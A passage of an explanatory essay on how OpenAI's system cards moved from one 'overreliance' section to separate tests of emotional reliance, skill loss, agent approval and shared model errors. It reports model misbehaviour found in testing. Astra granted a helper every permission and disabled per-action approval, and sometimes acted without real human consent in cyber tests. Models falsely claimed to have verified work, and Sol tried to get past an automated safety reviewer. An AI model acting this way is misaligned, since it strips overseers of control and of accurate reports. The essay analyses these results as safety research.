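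OpenAI's interest in emotional reliance predated the lawsuit and the inquiry. It had announced further study in August 2024 and had research under way by May 2025. The legal and regulatory pressure more plausibly affected how soon OpenAI finished its tests and how much it published than whether it developed them, since a company that has to explain to a regulator how it monitors attachment has good reason to have measurements ready.

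### The tests of October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. It described the update on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and announced that its baseline safety tests for future models would include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm, which it already tested for. Six months earlier, OpenAI had studied emotional reliance only as a research project, which played no part in release decisions.

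OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. In its example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The model thanks him and asks what makes these conversations easier. It also tells him that it is there to add to what people give him, not to replace them. The question may help him think about his friendships, but it also gives him a reason to continue the conversation with the model.

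The score is called "not_unsafe". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains how it works:

1. OpenAI collects difficult conversations, more than 1,000 of them for emotional reliance.
2. The model under test writes a reply.
3. A grading model decides whether the reply contains anything that OpenAI's policy disallows.
4. The score is the share of replies that pass.

The version of GPT-5 Instant from 15 August scored 0.507, and the October version scored 0.976. OpenAI also had clinicians rate replies, and it estimated the change in real conversations. The figures for emotional reliance differ a good deal:

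| Measure | Earlier model | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | GPT-5, August version | 95% (from 49.3% to 2.4% of replies) |
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5, August version | About 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their figure doesn't contradict the others. All three figures show improvement. But the largest improvement, from 0.507 to 0.976, comes from the test that OpenAI designed and a machine graded, and that result alone would give readers too favorable an impression.

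OpenAI's headline claim was a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards. It estimated a reduction of 80% for emotional reliance and 65% each for self-harm and severe symptoms such as psychosis.

The same addendum shows that the October model did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a hard test of about 4,000 short factual questions. Its hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52, and its accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44. The update greatly improved the model's handling of emotional reliance but did not reduce the factual errors that had been the GPT-4 card's main concern.

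#### How many people it concerns

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The 0.15% would be 750,000 people, based on the 500 million weekly users the company had cited in April.

The estimate is uncertain because the condition is rare. If 1,000 of a million users are unusually attached, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The resulting estimate would be 0.19%, when the true rate is 0.10%. A detector that missed more cases could instead produce an underestimate. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved.

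### The scores in 2026

OpenAI later changed the test. In the cards for GPT-5.6, a simulated user talks to the model and responds to what it writes, so that a conversation can go wrong gradually. The older test graded one reply to a fixed conversation. The new score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy, so it isn't comparable with the 0.976 from October 2025. These are the results for emotional reliance:

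| July 2026 card | Score | August 2026 card | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.857 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.953 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.915 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.976 | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 0.965 |
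| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.957 | | |

OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards, since policies, graders and test cases change. Within the July card, the share of messages that broke the policy rose from 1.5% for GPT-5.4 to 8.5% for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol reversed only about half of that increase. A good score for one model evidently doesn't guarantee a good score for the next, which is a strong reason to test every release.

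The August version of Sol also scored lower than the model it replaced, at 0.961 against 0.989. OpenAI judged that this difference could be due to chance, though a drop in the self-harm score was too large to be. When OpenAI tested the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesired replies on any of these subjects, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

Because the score counts messages, it also doesn't show how many people are affected. If the model writes 20 messages in each of 100 conversations, a score of 0.953 means that 94 of the 2,000 messages break the policy. The same score could result from one slip in each of 94 conversations or from bad behavior throughout five conversations, which would be far more worrying for those five users.

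In August OpenAI also published its first scores for users under 18. The policy for these users is stricter, and the model must not engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.937, a difference OpenAI did not consider statistically significant.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, which came out in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both in the simulated conversations and in the tests for teenagers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later that month, did about as well in the simulations as their predecessors. OpenAI also renamed the metric from "not_unsafe" to "safe". The old name was more exact, because the metric still counts only messages that don't violate a policy.

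### How much the scores can show

One concern is that a model does the grading. If OpenAI uses the same written guide to train its chatbot and instruct its grader, the chatbot may learn to use phrases that score well, such as a reminder to see friends, without handling the person any better. The best evidence against this is that the clinicians' ratings also improved, though by less.

But two clinicians judging the same reply agreed 71% to 77% of the time across the three subjects, which OpenAI described as fair. How far this exceeds chance depends on how often they approved replies. Two raters who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. When experts differ this much about what makes a good reply, a score of 0.976 measures consistency with OpenAI's written policy more than good care. An automated grader can apply that policy the same way every time, which makes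 it useful for comparing one model with the next.

OpenAI also chose the test cases, basing them on conversations that its existing models handled badly. Choosing hard cases is sensible, because every model would soon get full marks on an easy test, but it also exaggerates improvement. If two models each fail 10 conversations in 100, with no overlap, a test built from the old model's failures gives the old model 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally good. This may account for some of the rise in October 2025. The 80% estimate from real conversations is more persuasive than the test's 95% because it doesn't depend on those hand-picked cases.

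A deeper limitation is that these scores all measure the model's replies rather than their effect on users. Someone could receive a hundred faultless messages every evening, each encouraging him to ring his brother, and never ring him, yet the model would score 1.0. Another user with plenty of friends might get one gushing message, laugh at it and forget it, and the score would drop. OpenAI can test replies before a release, whereas a trial with people takes weeks, so it is reasonable to use the test to decide whether a model is ready. But to learn whether a better score leaves people less attached, OpenAI would have to repeat something like the 2025 trial with two versions of a model and compare how attached their users become.

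The tests also raise the question of who decides what counts as too attached. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the Astra card, notes that the simulated conversations test compliance with OpenAI's policies, "which may or may not correspond with what you want."

*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* similarly suggests that a very high score on eating disorders might reflect replies that aren't good for the user.

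Adults may reasonably want company from a chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost something they valued, and OpenAI soon brought the old model back for paying customers. Probably some of these users were unhealthily attached to the model and others knew what they liked.

OpenAI allows companionship in the Model Spec's section "Respect real-world ties," and its definition of emotional reliance requires some harm to the rest of the user's life. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. This rule is narrower than the one for teenagers and leaves adults considerable freedom.

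The rule allows warmth, but the scoring penalizes only violations of the attachment policy, so a model that answered every friendly remark coldly would get full marks. OpenAI also tests for unnecessary refusals and found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. That result covers harmless requests in general, so it doesn't show whether the model gives lonely adults the company they ask for.

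## The parts that lost their place: skill loss, weak oversight and shared errors

OpenAI can score a reply for flattery or attachment without observing the user. It can't do this for some parts of the 2023 category, because a single reply doesn't show that a programmer has lost a skill, a user has approved a payment without reading it, or ten banks have made the same mistake.

### What happened to the heading

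Six months after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covered a version that could interpret images. It has no section on overreliance but describes one of the clearest cases of it. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for visually impaired people, had used the model to describe photos from users' phones. Its pilot grew from nearly 200 testers to 16,000, who asked for 25,000 descriptions a day. Some testers reported that the tool made basic errors with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence", such as listing an item that wasn't on the menu.

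A blind user often can't compare a description with the photo, so advice to evaluate it critically wouldn't help much. Be My Eyes instead told people not to rely on the tool for certain tasks, including reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens and crossing the street. It also let them switch to a human volunteer, who could check the result. This is more practical than most of the advice in the GPT-4 card, but OpenAI didn't report how many testers followed it.

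Later cards deal with neighbouring subjects in different places:

| System card | Closest material on overreliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | A section called "Overreliance" |
| GPT-4V, September 2023 | Warnings to blind users, and red teamers' reports of errors in an authoritative tone |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | A remark on "over-reliance and dependence" in the section on emotional reliance |
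| o1, December 2024 | A reminder to check answers, in a section on deception |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | A hallucination test |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Separate tests of factual errors, emotional reliance, false reports of work and unapproved actions |

GPT-4's system card appears to be the last with an "Overreliance" heading. The heading was missing from the GPT-4V card in September 2023 and had not returned by February 2025. OpenAI presented the GPT-4V card as building on its earlier work, so the omission there is weak evidence that the company had lost interest.

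OpenAI still raised concerns about overreliance after it dropped the heading. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reported that OpenAI considered o1-preview, an early version of o1, more convincing than previous models in certain areas. This increased the risk that people would rely on its hallucinations, even though it hallucinated less than GPT-4o on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had made the same argument about GPT-4.

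In the full o1 card, OpenAI (2024) looked for deception by having GPT-4o read the reasoning behind 102,443 answers. It flagged 43 as "intentional hallucinations", in which o1 made something up and its reasoning suggested that the information was false. Most came from requests for articles, books or websites that o1 couldn't look up, much like Schwartz's requests for cases. OpenAI called the results a reminder to "always check the answers generated by LLMs", which is sound advice that few ChatGPT users will find in a technical document.

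The GPT-4.5 card shows more clearly how overreliance could drop out of a system card. It has no section on societal impacts, which is where OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in the GPT-4o card. OpenAI (2025) also chose to reuse tests derived from earlier red teaming instead of having people red-team the new model directly, because the existing tests were still difficult enough. Those tests covered subjects such as extremism, self-harm and planning attacks. Rerunning them is an easy way to compare models on known dangers, but it can't show whether students have stopped doing their own work. GPT-4.5 was a research preview that OpenAI did not consider a frontier model, which may partly explain the narrower card.

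### Learning less, and losing what one knew

OpenAI's 2023 warning that people might lose skills or never learn them came without evidence, but researchers have since tested both claims.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers assigned classes to practise with their books and notes alone, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a tutor version that gave hints but not the answer.

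| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These percentages are relative. If students with books and notes averaged 30 points out of 100 on the exam, those who had used the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 25. The chatbot users didn't think they had learned less, which is understandable, since their practice scores had gone up.

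The tutor version avoided the harm but didn't improve exam results, despite the large gain in practice. It is also unclear which of its features helped, because it both withheld answers and had the correct solutions in its instructions. The ordinary chatbot was right only about half the time, so the students who used it may have learned less because they copied answers, because many of those answers were wrong, or both.

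Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 mostly junior programmers as they used a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz about the library afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

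The gap was largest on questions about debugging. That is a problem if programmers are expected to check a model's code, because a person who hasn't learned how a library fails is less likely to notice when the model misuses it. Some participants who asked the assistant for explanations still did well, but they had chosen to work that way, so they may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

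Both experiments studied people who were still learning. The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during the examination. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

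If a decline in the doctors' skill explains the whole difference, they missed growths in 60 more patients per thousand. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The AI was an image detector that marks spots on a screen, so the effect may not be the same size for a chatbot.

The evidence that people learn less with AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lose skills they already have. Neither kind of study fits easily into a system card, because measuring what a thousand students had learned would take OpenAI weeks, while it can grade a thousand replies in an afternoon. It could still run a learning trial once a year, similar to the one it ran with the MIT Media Lab on loneliness and dependence.

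OpenAI responded in July 2025 by adding a study mode to ChatGPT, which guides students with questions and hints. The Turkish experiment suggests that this design is sensible. But students can switch it off whenever they want the answer, and they probably will when a deadline is close.

### Approving what an agent does

When a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong account number for his landlord, he still has to type it into his banking app, and he may notice the mistake as he does. An agent that pays the rent for him might only ask "Send $1,400 to Oak Street Properties?", and once he approves, the money is gone. He also hasn't seen the forty steps that led to the question, and he can't object to anything the agent did without asking him.

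The effect of his review depends on three quantities. Let *h* be the number of harmful actions the agent would otherwise take, *a* the share of them it asks about first, and *r* the share of those requests that the user refuses. Then:

Harmful actions carried out = *h* × (1 − *a* × *r*)

Suppose an agent would take 20 harmful actions in 1,000 tasks and asks the user for approval before about 90% of them. If the user refuses half of these harmful requests, 11 harmful actions go through. If he refuses only a tenth, about 18 do. At that lower refusal rate, asking about every harmful action would barely help, since 18 would still go through, and the extra questions might make him even less attentive.

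OpenAI's published tests mostly concern *h* and *a*. The *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers an agent that uses a web browser, reports that the agent asked for confirmation before risky steps 92% of the time on a set of 607 tasks. On some sensitive sites, such as email, Operator also had a "watch mode" that paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. This ensures that someone is present, but not that they are paying attention.

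By September 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. A confirmation policy told the model when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. These are some of the results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
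| Any misaligned outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol but a small one to Astra, which was already much more careful. The table doesn't measure how carefully a person would have answered the models' requests for approval. If the policy reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions only by turning them into such requests, and users approved half of those, unwanted transactions would be back up to 22.7%, though they would no longer count as unauthorised because the user had approved them.

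A user who reviews finished work also depends on the agent's own account of it. OpenAI tests for false reports in coding tasks, such as a false claim to have verified something, because they make a model harder to supervise. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made misleading claims about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI had picked tasks likely to provoke such claims, so the ratio is more informative than either model's rate would be. A user who trusts the agent's reports is safer when fewer of them are false, but is no more likely to check the work.

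Oversight can also fail when the user never sees the decision that matters. In one of OpenAI's simulations, someone asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing software tests and merge the changes under certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission across the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. OpenAI classed this as something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Even a careful user would have had no later confirmation requests in which to catch it.

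An agent that asks for permission may still act before a person answers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where it could attack targets outside its task. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%). It sometimes recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated. Astra also often considered that the setting might be fake, so these figures may not predict what it would do for a real customer.

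#### How people actually review

There is less evidence on *r*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

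This could be growing carelessness, but the interruptions suggest that some people had switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when it went wrong. Supervising this way may catch more problems than clicking "approve" fifty times. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions people missed.

To measure how often its staff approve harmful AI actions, a company would have to know which actions were harmful. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes planting deliberate mistakes in AI output and checking whether people notice. A company could slip ten bad payment requests into a month of harmless test requests and count how many its staff approved. OpenAI could hardly do this to customers without their consent, but it could do it with volunteers or its own employees.

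OpenAI has instead shifted some of the review work from people to a model. In its coding tool, Codex, Auto-review uses a second model to judge certain commands and block those it judges unsafe. Unlike a person's, the model's reviews don't become less careful through boredom after hundreds of requests. OpenAI found that after a refusal, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none, but the test doesn't show how often the reviewing model approves commands it should have blocked.

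Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that as models do more on their own, "we have to be able to trust them more". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quoted her as saying that the company had therefore taken care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended. If people are bad at reviewing an agent's work, improving the agent is the right priority. But this goal differs from the one in the GPT-4 card, where OpenAI wanted users to trust the model less readily.

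### When everyone asks the same model

In the GPT-4 card's example, banks rely on the same model, and their correlated decisions could create a new danger to the whole financial system.

Suppose ten banks each have a 10% chance of misjudging a risk. On average one of them gets it wrong, whether they work separately or all follow the same model. But the chance that at least five are wrong is about 0.16% if they err independently and 10% if they all accept the same model's answer. Each bank may have made a reasonable choice, particularly if the model is as good as its own analysts, but an overreliance rate computed for each bank separately would not show the higher risk of many banks making the same mistake.

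Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms competing for job candidates. They showed that the firms' decisions can get worse overall when all of them switch to the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before. A firm that judges candidates in its own way may spot a good one the others missed, but it loses that advantage when every firm uses the same ranking.

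Using different models may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

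This also affects people who ask a second chatbot to check the first, since the teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* were misled more often when AIs agreed on a wrong answer. A reviewing model like the one in Codex may likewise approve mistakes it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as they become more capable.

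None of this measures what banks do. In a 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed market correlations and dependence on a few suppliers among the main weaknesses. To estimate the size of the risk, a regulator would need to know which institutions use which models, for which decisions, and how often people overrule the models. OpenAI knows part of this for its own customers. A system card is unlikely to supply the rest, because it covers one model and is published on the day of that model's release.

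### How other organisations drew the category

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, also moved away from the word. Its first top ten for language-model applications, in 2023, included "Overreliance", but the 2025 edition replaced it with "Misinformation". The new entry still describes overreliance as a related problem, but its title refers to what the model produces. This makes some sense for developers with a checklist, because they can fix false output more directly than a user's habits. The list has a separate entry for "Excessive Agency", which recommends human approval for high-impact actions.

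The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates problems in how people interact with AI from false output. In its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), the category "Human-AI Configuration" covers over-reliance, automation bias, emotional entanglement and unjustified aversion to AI, while "Confabulation" covers false output. NIST also mentions algorithmic monoculture as an example of a risk that extends beyond any one system. The profile is voluntary, and including a risk in a broad category doesn't guarantee that anyone measures it.

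Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses overreliance by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override the system and to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

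The second check is stronger than the awareness requirement, because someone who knows about automation bias can still give in to it when tired. If two reviewers each independently miss 30% of false matches, both will miss 9%, but that figure may be much closer to 30% if the second reviewer knows what the first decided. The Act's duties also cover only high-risk uses, so they would protect people an employer screens with AI but probably not a tenant who asks a chatbot about his appeal.

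| Organisation | Where overreliance appears | Main focus |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 | Within "Misinformation" | The model's output |
| NIST, 2024 | Within "Human-AI Configuration" | How people and systems interact |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Within the duty of human oversight | The person who supervises |

Microsoft, for which Passi and Vorvoreanu wrote their 2022 review, still uses the word "overreliance" in its guidance for product teams. It attributes overreliance mainly to designs that make errors hard to spot, which places responsibility on the company that builds the product and treats the model's answers as only part of the problem. OpenAI could have kept "overreliance" as a heading in the same way.

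### Narrowed or split?

OpenAI may have narrowed the category to what it could score in a model's answers. The published scores fit this reading well, since none of them measures whether users check more, learn less or approve everything.

But the pattern in the scores doesn't prove that OpenAI decided to narrow its treatment of overreliance. It may have dropped the wider discussion because system cards became documents about a single release, with tests that staff must finish before launch. Outside its system cards, OpenAI has also published research on users. The case for a deliberate narrowing would be stronger if internal documents showed that OpenAI had considered measuring skill loss or careless review and decided against it, or if its product teams did no such work, but outsiders can't see either.

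The other reading is that OpenAI split an unwieldy category into parts it could test. OpenAI had already written in the GPT-4 card that mitigating overreliance "requires multiple defenses", and it makes little sense to give one score to problems as different as false citations, lonely users' emotional reliance and programmers losing their skills. The split worked best for emotional reliance, which now has its own policy and test.

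The split accounts for the whole category only if each part has a successor somewhere, even outside the system cards. Skill loss is addressed by study mode, but no measure of it is published regularly. Agents have a confirmation policy, but there is no measure of how well people review the actions they confirm. It is hard to find any successor for shared errors, as in the example of the banks.

The split reading also assumes that better scores for models mean less overreliance among people. OpenAI could test this by giving volunteers two successive models, planting the same errors in the output of both, and counting how many the volunteers catch. The newer model's better scores would represent a real reduction in risk if volunteers caught as many errors with it, but if they caught far fewer, the weaker checking that OpenAI predicted in 2023 would cancel out some of the improvement.
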